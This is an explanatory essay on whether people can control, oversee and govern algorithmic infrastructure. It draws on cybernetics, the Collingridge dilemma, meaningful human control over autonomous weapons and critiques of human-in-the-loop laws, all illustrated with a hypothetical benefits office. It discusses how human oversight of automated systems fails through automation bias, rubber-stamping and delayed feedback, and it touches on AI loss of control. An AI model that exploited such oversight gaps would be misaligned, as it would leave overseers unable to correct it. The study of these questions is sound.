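# Control and Governability of Digital Systems: Can People Oversee Algorithmic Infrastructure Without Dominating It?

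## What it means to control, oversee or govern an algorithmic system

Algorithmic infrastructure consists of automated systems that other activities depend on, together with the people and organisations that run them. Examples include payment networks, benefits systems, cloud computing, online platforms and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). These systems make more decisions, and make them faster, than any group of people could direct one by one. Since the 1940s, engineers and political theorists have argued over whether people can control such systems, and how much power those who control them gain over everyone else.

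Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compared communities forming around AI agents and found that they used the phrase "human control" to mean different things. Where people were deploying agents, it meant limits on what an agent may do, while in more social settings it meant legitimacy, identity and accountability. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that legal requirements for "human oversight" may write vague ideas of oversight and control into law.

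### What makes a system infrastructure

A spreadsheet that one clerk uses to sort letters is an algorithmic system, but it is hardly infrastructure, because infrastructure has other people depending on it. A landlord who counts on a tenant's housing benefit arriving on Friday depends on the benefits software without ever having seen it. Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019), in *Algorithmic governance*, expect algorithmic systems to become part of daily routine until people take them for granted, as they do almost all established infrastructure.

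Infrastructure also spans multiple organisations, so no single body is responsible for all of it. In their introduction to *Governing the Digital Society*, van Dijck, van Es and colleagues (2025) describe governments whose everyday operations depend on platforms, data, algorithms, chips and servers from a few large technology companies. A minister may therefore be responsible for a service that runs mostly on technology the government does not own.

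Control also depends on what would happen if the system were switched off. A department can have full legal authority to shut down its payment system but no other way to pay people next week. Using that authority would then do much of the harm the department wants to prevent.

### Control, oversight and governability in a benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office uses software that compares claimants' records with tax and housing data and stops 1,000 payments a day that look suspect. One of four caseworkers must confirm each stop, so each caseworker has 250 cases a day, or a little under two minutes per case in an eight-hour day without breaks. The office has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or may override, an automated decision.

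Control is the capacity to determine or constrain what a system does, before or while it acts. In the office, it belongs to whoever can change the software, whether that is the engineer who edits a rule or the director who orders a higher threshold of suspicion to reduce the daily stops to 200. A caseworker who rejects a stop controls only that one payment, and the software will continue to flag the same kind of claimant.

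Who has control therefore depends on whom one asks about and at what level, a point that Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, build into a broader definition. For them, to be in control is to be able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and to reset them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
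- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety;
- subordinate parts whose own goals fit the larger one.

Four caseworkers don't have the capacity to handle 1,000 stops. The broader definition also separates controlling the software from getting the right result, a distinction people tend to miss when they talk about controlling software. The director could control every line of the program and still fail to pay the right people, or could pay them reliably while leaving most of the program's workings to others.

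Oversight means watching, reviewing and judging a system's conduct, with or without the power to change it. An auditor who samples last month's stops and reports that one in ten was wrong oversees the software but does not control it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, sorts the oversight of AI agents into three practices: auditing after the event, monitoring while work is under way, and steering, which means shaping an agent's task and permissions before it starts. The auditor does the first, and the caseworkers try to do the second. Steering is also a form of control, which is one reason people often confuse oversight with control.

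According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), human approval is little more than a formality unless the reviewer has good enough evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in and some way to change the result. The caseworkers have the authority, but they have hardly any time and see only the evidence on the screen. They are also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it, and confirming the output becomes easier after they have done it two hundred times.

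Governability is the degree to which a system, its governors and the relations between them allow people to set, revise and enforce limits and to correct failures. The benefits office is governable to the extent that someone can cap how many payments the software stops each day, repay claimants who wrongly lost money, and withdraw the software while payments continue by another route. No one has to foresee or approve each stop. Governability depends on officials who are willing and able to act as well as on the code, because an emergency switch adds very little if no official dares to press it.

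Designers can make this easier or harder. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) calls for systems for public governance to be governable, contestable and interpretable from the start. It borrows a model from modular software, in which independent components work together through clear interfaces and no central component controls the rest. For the office, that could mean a payment system that keeps running when staff disconnect the fraud software.

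Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a decision or rule and have it changed. A claimant might appeal a decision and get the money back, or force the office to drop a rule, such as a faulty test for fraud. Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can question it and impose consequences. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into information, debate and judgment. If the director publishes figures but no committee can demand an explanation or punish a bad one, the office has provided information without facing debate or judgment.

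### Two senses of "dominating"

To dominate a system can mean to master it, commanding it so completely that it does only what its master intends. In the republican political theory that the philosopher Philip Pettit has done much to revive, domination is a relation between people in which one party has uncontrolled power to interfere in another's choices, whether or not it uses that power.

In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed a book by the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener in *Le Monde*. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would gather data on markets and opinion and calculate how events would probably unfold. It would make the state that had it the best-informed player in every game. Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but he worried that a person or a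 group might use it to increase their control over everyone else. He thought the same danger could exist without any hardware, because he also considered an organisation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" to be a machine.

The office can master its software without dominating anyone. Suppose its engineers wrote every rule and can predict each time the software will stop a payment. Suppose also that the director must give reasons for each stop, that payments continue during an appeal, and that an independent tribunal can overrule the office within a week.

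Domination can also exist without mastery. Suppose a statistical model that nobody in the building can predict replaces the rules, claimants can no longer appeal, and the director can stop any payment at will. The director then has little control over the model but unchecked power over the claimants. A kind director might never use that power, but the claimants would still depend on that kindness. Better engineering therefore does not by itself protect anyone from domination, because a more controllable system only lets an unchecked director use that power more precisely.

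Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used slavery to explain a difficulty with mastery. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, yet "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Wiener thought that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman must often have directed his master's actions. The analogy proves nothing about machines, but he also cited draughts programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

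People who lose mastery of a system can still keep some control over it. Wiener observed that if the builder of a chess machine fixes the rules of chess as constraints, the machine can still learn tactics freely. If the builder lets the machine's learning change the rules too, it may turn without notice into a machine that does something else. The builder who fixes the rules can't predict the machine's next move but knows it will be legal.

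### Where the question comes from

The study of control as a subject in its own right grew out of work on aiming anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War. A gunner had to aim at where a plane would be when the shell arrived, and planes had become too fast for older methods of aiming. While working on this problem, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow saw the importance of feedback. A feedback device measures the difference between the intended motion and the actual one, and uses that difference as a new input to bring the two closer. Ships' steering engines use feedback, as do people when they reach for a pencil.

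Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, named the field and defined it as "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal". He took the name from the Greek word for steersman. The same Greek word, through Latin, gave English "govern" and "governor", which engineers use for a device that regulates an engine's speed.

Control depends on communication because a controller needs feedback to correct errors. Wiener compared a lack of feedback to ataxia, in which patients have sound muscles but cannot sense where their limbs are. Too much correction is as bad as too little. If feedback is too abrupt, or delayed in certain ways, a rudder overshoots, swings back too far and can end up oscillating wildly. The benefits office has a similar feedback loop, in which successful appeals show how many payments were wrongly stopped and the director adjusts the threshold. If appeals take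 eighteen months, the director may be responding to errors from a version of the software that is no longer in use.

By 1960 the delay had become Wiener's chief worry. In his article that year, he argued that people may be able in principle to criticise everything a machine does, yet do so long after their criticism matters. He gave the example of a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum output. Its owner can stop the machines at any time, but may go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

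How far this applies to societies is open to dispute. Mueller, in *Control*, points out that the founding definition covers machines and animals but not societies. A society has no single steersman or goal, and Mueller argues that the people being controlled should exert some of the control through their feedback. As a warning, he cites Cybersyn, Stafford Beer's attempt in the 1970s to run Chile's economy from a central computing hub, which never collected the data needed even to monitor that economy. The difference also matters in the benefits office, because a claimant may appeal to challenge the system's goal, whereas the feedback used to steer a ship only measures how far it has strayed from a course someone else chose.

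David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, extended the problem of timing from single machines to whole technologies. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can change a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's own example was the car, as retold in Croy (1996), *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, too much else had grown up around the car for it to be changed easily.

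Collingridge called this hardening entrenchment. It is partly technical, since changing one developed technology means changing the others that depend on it. It is also political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. In the first month of using its software, the benefits office could drop it in an afternoon, but would have few completed appeals to learn from. Five years later it would have thousands, but it might also have lost the staff who once checked claims by hand, and the housing department might be using the software's flags for its own decisions.

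Collingridge doubted that anyone could predict the effects of a new technology, so he recommended corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and at little expense, and then undo. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that a developer who can predict nothing cannot tell how much of it is worth paying for. This is a good objection to the claim that every technology should be corrigible, but it is weaker for benefits software, because the office can be confident from the first day that some payments will be stopped wrongly and can estimate what a missed payment does to a household. A harder problem, which Genus and Stirling note, is that Collingridge never settled who counts as an affected party or how such people could gain real influence over decisions.

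### Three views and four questions

On one view, people can still design algorithmic systems to remain under meaningful human control. This means that a system responds to relevant human reasons and that people can trace its conduct to someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Supporters would give caseworkers who use such software fewer cases and better evidence, and would name the people responsible for its rules.

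Sceptics reply that such repairs mostly produce an illusion of control, in which people appear to direct a system but lack the knowledge, time, authority or means to change what it does. The political theorist Langdon Winner expressed an early version of this suspicion. More recently, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that AI systems, once in use, become part of webs of feedback in which control is "partial, provisional, and often illusory".

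Others would aim for governability instead of mastery. By this they mean the capacity to set limits on a system, detect its failures, and stop, correct and contest what it does, with checks on those who govern it. This view accepts much of the sceptics' diagnosis but has to answer one of their objections, because *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* also warns of "a false sense of governability".

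The three views part on four questions, most of them partly matters of fact:

- **Do human overseers catch the errors they are asked to catch?** If the caseworkers find most of the wrongful stops once they have time and evidence, the case for designed control is strong. If they approve nearly everything even then, the sceptics have the better of it.
- **Can people keep a whole infrastructure within limits?** A cap on one office's software may achieve little when tax, housing and banking systems all react to one another.
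- **Can anyone be held accountable without control?** Supporters of meaningful human control tie responsibility to a person who could have acted otherwise. Defenders of governability think that an institution can answer for a system whose individual decisions nobody directed.
- **Which institutions make a system governable?** Courts, auditors, regulators and appeal bodies all offer some check, and each of them could fail to use its powers or acquire too much power of its own.

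## The view that meaningful human control can be designed in

Supporters of meaningful human control agree with the sceptics that the four caseworkers control very little, but they blame the design of the office and think a better design would give people real control. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues write in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (2024) that the ability to control an automated system is "not a matter of chance", because it depends heavily on how people design the system and its surroundings. They use horse riding as an example. The rider uses the bit and reins to convey where to go, without placing each hoof, and training makes the horse's response fairly predictable.

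### A demand that began with weapons

An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) reviews the main objections to such weapons. Machines may be unable to make distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between fighters and civilians. Some critics, including the Holy See, hold that no machine should control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced it is. There may also be nobody a court could fairly hold responsible if the weapon kills civilians by mistake.

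The campaign group Article 36 turned these worries into a demand for "meaningful human control". According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the group introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on the subject.

Armed forces often required only that an operator be somewhere "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains why critics found this too loose. Operators have little time, see only part of the situation and are prone to automation bias. Giving them the full picture would take long enough to defeat the purpose of automation. In the worst case, the operator is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a description Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote from earlier work on weapons.

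More than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty requiring meaningful human control. In 2023 states asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By October 2026, wording on human control had dropped out of the UN text, according to the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). A month later the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which they could do because the UN arms conference decides by consensus (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross published *Autonomous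 weapons* (2026), which urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. It repeated the call when the conference ended.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who work on the ethics of technology at Delft University of Technology, thought the demand for meaningful human control lacked a theory, which left lawmakers unsure what to require and engineers unsure what to build. They based one on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on when people are morally responsible for their actions. Fischer and Ravizza require that the mechanism behind a person's decision respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to help a stranger in the street and still be unable to go out. A brainwashed person does respond to reasons, but they are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den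 Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derive one condition for it from each requirement.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond demonstrably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. These reasons include goals, plans, norms and values as well as moral arguments. The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which people know something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. A targeting system, for example, must register children near a target if and only if they are there. If their presence changes the commander's reasons for attacking, the system's behaviour must change too.

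Good results do not prove that a system is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new photographs without a mistake. It was relying on snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had and the husky pictures lacked. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The second condition, tracing, starts from cases like that of the drunk driver, who may be incapable of a responsible decision at the moment of the crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to systems that many people build and run. At least one person involved in the design or use of the system must meet both of these requirements:

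- they understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have;
- they understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person has to meet both. The aim is partly to have someone to hold responsible after an accident, but mainly to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent one.

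### Three designs for the benefits office

Suppose the law requires the benefits office to stop payments to people who are not entitled to them and to avoid cutting off anyone who is.

In a design that meets both conditions, the software stops a payment without a caseworker's approval, but only if tax records show an income above the legal limit for two months running. The claimant first gets a letter with the figures and two weeks to correct them. Before launch, staff tested the software on pairs of invented claimants who differed in a single fact. The result changed with income but not with surname. The director has studied these tests and knows that the software handles irregular earnings badly, so she has excluded self-employed people from it. She knows that she will have to answer for wrongful stops, and she can suspend the software herself.

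A different design fails the tracking condition. A statistical model has learned from past investigations, in which people who committed fraud had often just changed their address and bank account. It flags those changes and scores well on last year's cases. But the software also stops payments to a woman who has a new address and account because she left a violent partner, and it keeps paying a fraudster who never moves house. It responds to changes of address rather than to fraud, as the image classifier responded to snow. The design still meets the tracing condition, because the director accepts responsibility for the software and has the training and data to discover the flaw.

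In the third design a caseworker signs every stop, and tracing still fails. The engineers know the software misreads the records of people who share a tenancy, but assume caseworkers will catch those errors. The caseworkers know their names are on the decisions, but believe the software has already checked the tenancy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, and commanders who feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the system and feels responsible for its use, which leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

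A director's signature alone would not satisfy the tracing condition for meaningful human control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) makes the same point about the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Naming the safety driver or a software engineer as responsible would not have been enough, because that person would also have needed the right training and a system that made it technically possible to act on the responsibility.

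### Why nobody has to approve each decision

Some scholars of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, think meaningful control requires a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks commanders can keep control without this if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an outcome from a distance in time and space, through technology and rules that other people follow.

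They do not think existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to know how well the weapon can follow the laws of war in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether staff could switch it off at once. A commander may have an official duty to consider all this without being able to do so. They conclude that a weapon of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if it started attacks without supervision in an unpredictable environment. They accept that later weapons might be, given better technology, better institutions and tight limits on where armed forces use them.

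Aviation already works this way. Airliners have systems that steer them away from collisions, and in a split-second emergency pilots normally defer to the system, although they can override it. Much of the pilot's responsibility therefore comes before the flight, when they check, or rely on others to check, that the cockpit will allow them to do their duty. Designers must make that check possible.

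Liu and Xu attribute to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven the principle that people must have the final say over lethal choices, but the 2018 paper does not require a human decision on each attack. The difference matters for infrastructure because no payment network could be under meaningful human control if that required a person to decide on every transaction.

### Control before, oversight after

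If control can come from preparation as well as approval, designers need to know which kinds of preparation work and when. Manheim and Homewood provide a map of the options by separating control from oversight. They class as control only operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either reviews what has already happened or works at the level of management and policy, where it can also be preventive. The benefits office could use several kinds of each:

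| Kind | When it works | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Technical control | Before operation | A programmed cap of 200 stops a day |
| Human control | Before or during operation | A caseworker who can block a stop before it takes effect |
| Preventive oversight | Before or during operation | Testers who look for wrongful stops before launch, or an alarm when stops suddenly rise |
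| Remedial oversight | Afterwards | An appeal that restores a payment |
| Oversight for future prevention | Afterwards | A published report on errors, so that other offices avoid them |

Preventive oversight depends on control, because an alarm about a sudden rise in stops protects nobody unless someone can then halt the software. Remedial oversight can work without the power to halt it, but only if people can undo the harm at an acceptable cost. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer. The benefits office can repay a month's rent, but it may not be able to reverse an eviction.

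Manheim and Homewood take two prerequisites for control from control theory, the mathematical study of how to steer systems. The designer must know the system and get enough feedback from it. People must also define in advance what the system may and may not do, or have someone judge this in real time. A car's fuel injector works too fast for anyone to supervise, yet engineers control it well because they know the system and can specify its limits.

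The benefits office comes reasonably close to this when its software applies written rules about income. Its weak point is feedback, which Manheim and Homewood warn sometimes masks errors. If a claimant is wrongly cut off and gives up without appealing, the case looks the same in the figures as one where benefits were correctly stopped.

Other systems fall well short. When a language model changes the code of a large program, developers can test the result, but Manheim and Homewood do not think real-time oversight of the changes means much, because even the program's developers often do not understand what the changes do. If a system's context changes or nobody has limited its scope of action, Manheim and Homewood consider it impossible to design controls that limit its failures, at least until researchers can build models of the world reliable enough to prove what the system will do. They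 are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems, but they doubt that control or oversight is a viable way to reduce the risk from many proposed autonomous systems, especially those with risks that nobody has yet identified.

The case for designed-in control is strong for a benefits rule or a payment limit, but much weaker for a general AI agent that works across many organisations.

### From conditions to design requirements

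Tracking and tracing do not specify what an engineer should build. Liu and Xu's proposal to divide authority by risk is one way to fill this gap. AI may decide alone on routine matters such as data entry. In medium-risk work such as content moderation, it may only make proposals, under human supervision. In high-risk work such as surgery, it supports a person who makes the final decision. This is stricter than the 2018 account. If the office counts a lost month's income as high risk, a caseworker would probably have to make the final decision on each stop.

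Liu and Xu add that human decisions must take effect. If a doctor disputes an automated diagnosis, the system must let the doctor change it, and staff must then act on the changed version. In the office, when a caseworker rejects the software's decision to stop a payment, the payment must be restored, and the software must not stop it again the next morning on the same evidence. They also want interfaces that fit the way people think, because people cannot use their authority over a system if they cannot follow what is on the screen.

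Designers can also make the task easier instead of improving the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. The office's exclusion of self-employed people also makes the task easier.

*AI that Glitters is not Gold* (Kuilman, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Delft, includes contestability among its requirements. Designers cannot know in advance every detail that will matter, so Kuilman would let people contest a system throughout its life and have it adapted in response. The thesis also proposes limiting how many users a system has, to slow the entrenchment that worried Collingridge. For instance, a benefits office could start with one district and keep its manual process running elsewhere.

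For each safeguard, Manheim and Homewood would have developers record which risk it addresses, who is involved, what has to be true for it to work, how it could fail, and when someone will review it. Such a record would quickly expose the flaw in the third design. The engineers would have to write that it depends on caseworkers checking shared tenancies, and someone could then ask the caseworkers whether they do.

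Manheim and Homewood also want developers to repeat the review whenever the use of a system changes. A self-driving car may rely on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain, but that safeguard disappears once parents use the car to send children to school alone. They sort organisations into five levels of maturity. At the lowest, teams have not defined their risks and publish nothing about their controls. Manheim and Homewood would treat any controls there as "safety-washing" that gives false assurance. At the highest, teams publish the risks and their safeguards before using the system, even internally, and watch for new risks. Writing "a human is in the loop" proves nothing at any level, which matters for laws that require human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act.

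### Whose reasons count when they conflict?

Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant reasons, but these often conflict. Kozlovski argues that in many such cases no option is best. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. The benefits office faces a similar choice when it has strong but inconclusive evidence that a family with three children is not entitled to its payments. The office has a duty to protect public money and a duty to keep children fed, so a reasonable official could either stop the payments or continue them.

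Kozlovski examines several proposals for handling conflicts. Herman Veluwenkamp would have systems track only normative reasons, meaning good reasons rather than whatever motivates someone. A car would then refuse to drive over a neighbour's flower bed for a passenger who wanted revenge. It might also refuse to take a gambler to the casino with a child's college fund, but Kozlovski doubts that a car should make that decision. Other researchers would set moral boundaries in advance, so that the car stays on the road but takes its passenger to any destination.

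Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons on a scale from immediate wishes to more distant aims such as safety. A car may follow an immediate wish only if that wish does not conflict with a more distant aim. In their example, a driver named Lucy takes the wheel because she feels like driving. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control.

The ranking works well for Lucy, but Kozlovski finds that none of these proposals solves the general problem. Good reasons can conflict even inside agreed boundaries, and ranking them precisely requires a common unit that may not exist. An officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages, for example, can negotiate or punish, and no calculation will show which is better.

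Supporters can reply that the software could identify the hard cases and send them to a person instead of resolving every conflict itself. Kozlovski puts this forward as one option for further research. It works if hard cases are rare, but if they are common, the caseworkers will again have 250 cases a day to handle.

A conflict between people is harder to deal with than a conflict between reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, so they may belong to an operator, a designer or a legislator. They accept the uncomfortable result that a commander has meaningful human control over a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war if she knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, because the weapon does what she wants and she is clearly culpable. By the same logic, the benefits office's second design could pass if the director had known about the address changes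 and wanted to cut off people who move.

They reply that meaningful human control is necessary for a good system but not sufficient. This is consistent, and the condition is still useful because it at least identifies someone to blame. But it does not protect claimants whose reasons the system leaves out. Kuilman's demand for contestability goes further, because it would give those claimants a way to get their reasons into the system.

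### Can anyone measure it?

A requirement is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell whether a system meets it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking comes in degrees and depends more on how closely a system's behaviour matches its controllers' reasons than on how directly they steer it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, but do not give one. Tracing is no more precise. Kozlovski asks whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it usually behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic, and says that the framework is deliberately vague so that it can fit different settings. Manheim and Homewood call metrics for meaningful oversight rudimentary.

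They do suggest a simple one, which multiplies three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose that 100 of the office's 1,000 daily stops are wrong. If reviewers look at 40 of those 100, recognise 30 of the 40 as errors and put 27 of the 30 right, the score is

0.40 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.27,

so 73 wrongful stops a day remain. Doubling the coverage would double the score to 0.54 if nothing else changed. But if the same reviewers have to work twice as fast and therefore recognise only half as many of the errors they see, the score stays at 0.27. How well overseers detect errors in practice is a matter for experiments. To find its own rate, the office would need a separate team to investigate a random sample of stops in full, since reviewers cannot count the errors they miss.

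The two conditions also allow more direct tests. An auditor could test tracking with pairs of invented claimants, like those in the first design, to see whether the right facts change the result. To test tracing, the auditor could ask the director to predict what the software will do with twenty unfamiliar cases, and then to suspend it in a drill. A director who gets most of the cases wrong, or has to ask a contractor for the password, does not meet the tracing condition in any useful sense.

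These tests are better at revealing failures than at proving success, because paired cases vary only the facts testers think of. If testers don't think of women who have left a violent partner, for example, they won't test what happens to them.

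## The view that control is an illusion

A director who cannot predict what her own software will do lacks control of one system, but sceptics doubt that people control technology more generally. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* calls the control that people thought they had over technology "a mirage" and argues that nobody is in charge of the complex systems that now run global society. It adds that people never had total control of technology, which supporters of meaningful human control can accept because they never asked for total control.

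Remarks like these run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a claim about policy. People cannot do the overseeing that laws assign to them, so those laws legitimise flawed systems.
- Edward Lee, in *Are We Losing Control?*, makes a claim about history. Technology evolves together with its users and nobody designs it from above, so people can nudge it but not direct it.
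- Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, makes a claim about politics. Mastery is a misleading ideal, because large systems reshape the ends that people built them to serve.

A person could accept any one of these and reject the other two. Ji (2026) describes a different illusion in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, in which people who take advice from AI, about a career for example, appear to choose their own future while losing some of their ability to form and revise goals.

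### Green on laws that require human oversight

By human oversight, Green means a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. An example is a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score that favours releasing a defendant before trial. Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight of government algorithms. They comprise 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He found three approaches:

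| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions that are "solely" automated | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A token human signature is enough to escape the restriction |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often override algorithms in the wrong cases |
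| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients either do not help or are very hard to achieve |

Green's argument from this survey has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many laws let governments use algorithms in important decisions on condition that people oversee them.
2. People cannot reliably do this overseeing.
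3. A safeguard that fails but looks reassuring makes it easier for officials to adopt flawed systems and to avoid blame for them. (This is the weakest premise.)
4. Such laws therefore legitimise flawed systems instead of protecting people from them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on. This supports the premise about what laws require, and later developments have not changed this. The survey also warns that approving each decision turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions.

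Green supports the premise that people cannot do the job of overseeing algorithms by citing studies in which judges, police officers and volunteers followed algorithms that were wrong or overrode ones that were right. These studies cover only the arrangements that researchers and governments have tried, so they don't show that people cannot do it. Green calls it an "open empirical question" how far better design could improve oversight. One promising technique is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. But he doubts that training or design could solve the problem completely. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. The argument requires only the weaker premise that overseers do not reliably catch errors under current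 laws.

Green supports the premise about false reassurance mainly with cases. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that cannot change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, and so there is no reason to use it.

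In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the three companies behind the system blamed its human operators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Police leaders and the vendors had put the system into use, but the detective became what some scholars call a moral crumple zone, the person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails.

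These cases show that oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable, but not how often this happens or what officials would have done without the reassurance. Some might have dropped the algorithm, but others might have automated the decision completely, in which case the law would have done some good.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise the phrase "human in the loop" and compare its use to greenwashing. In robotics, the phrase described an actual loop in which sensors sent information to an operator, whose instructions went back to the machine. A benefits decision has no such return path, so the phrase reveals little about what a caseworker sees or can change. A caseworker's involvement can even leave a claimant worse off, because some of the GDPR's protections apply only to solely automated decisions. Wilson and colleagues still think that people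 and machines can work well together. They advise anyone who encounters the phrase to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for that effect.

Green also objects that even overseers who never made a mistake could not make an unjust purpose just. If police use facial recognition to keep a neighbourhood under surveillance, an officer who catches every false match makes the surveillance more accurate and harder to oppose.

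### Green's alternative: prove it first

Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions. He does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone or to reject them altogether.

The agency first writes a report that answers two questions. One is whether an algorithm should have any part in the decision. Green thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by police, are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm becomes. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. Checking whether a claimant's income exceeds a legal limit takes little discretion, so a benefits office could leave it mostly to software that has passed open and rigorous tests. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an interview takes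 much more, and if the software is also unreliable, caseworkers should decide without it. In mixed cases, such as a reliable algorithm for a decision that needs a lot of discretion, people should decide by default. The office may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

Developers would also test whether the proposed combination of people and software works, first with members of the public, which is a quick way to find problems, and then with practitioners in a laboratory. The benefits office would have to show that caseworkers decide better with the software than without it, and that they can oversee it as the plan expects. After adopting the software, the office would keep monitoring the caseworkers, for instance by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group than for another.

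The agency then publishes the report, and cannot use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body has reviewed and approved it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to explain any surveillance technology they want to use. The City Council discusses the proposal at an open meeting before voting on it. State and federal agencies could instead follow the "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

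Green's work does not support the broader idea that all control fails. His evidence is about people who review individual decisions. This proposal uses a different form of control, in which an agency constrains what software does by refusing to use it until it passes a test.

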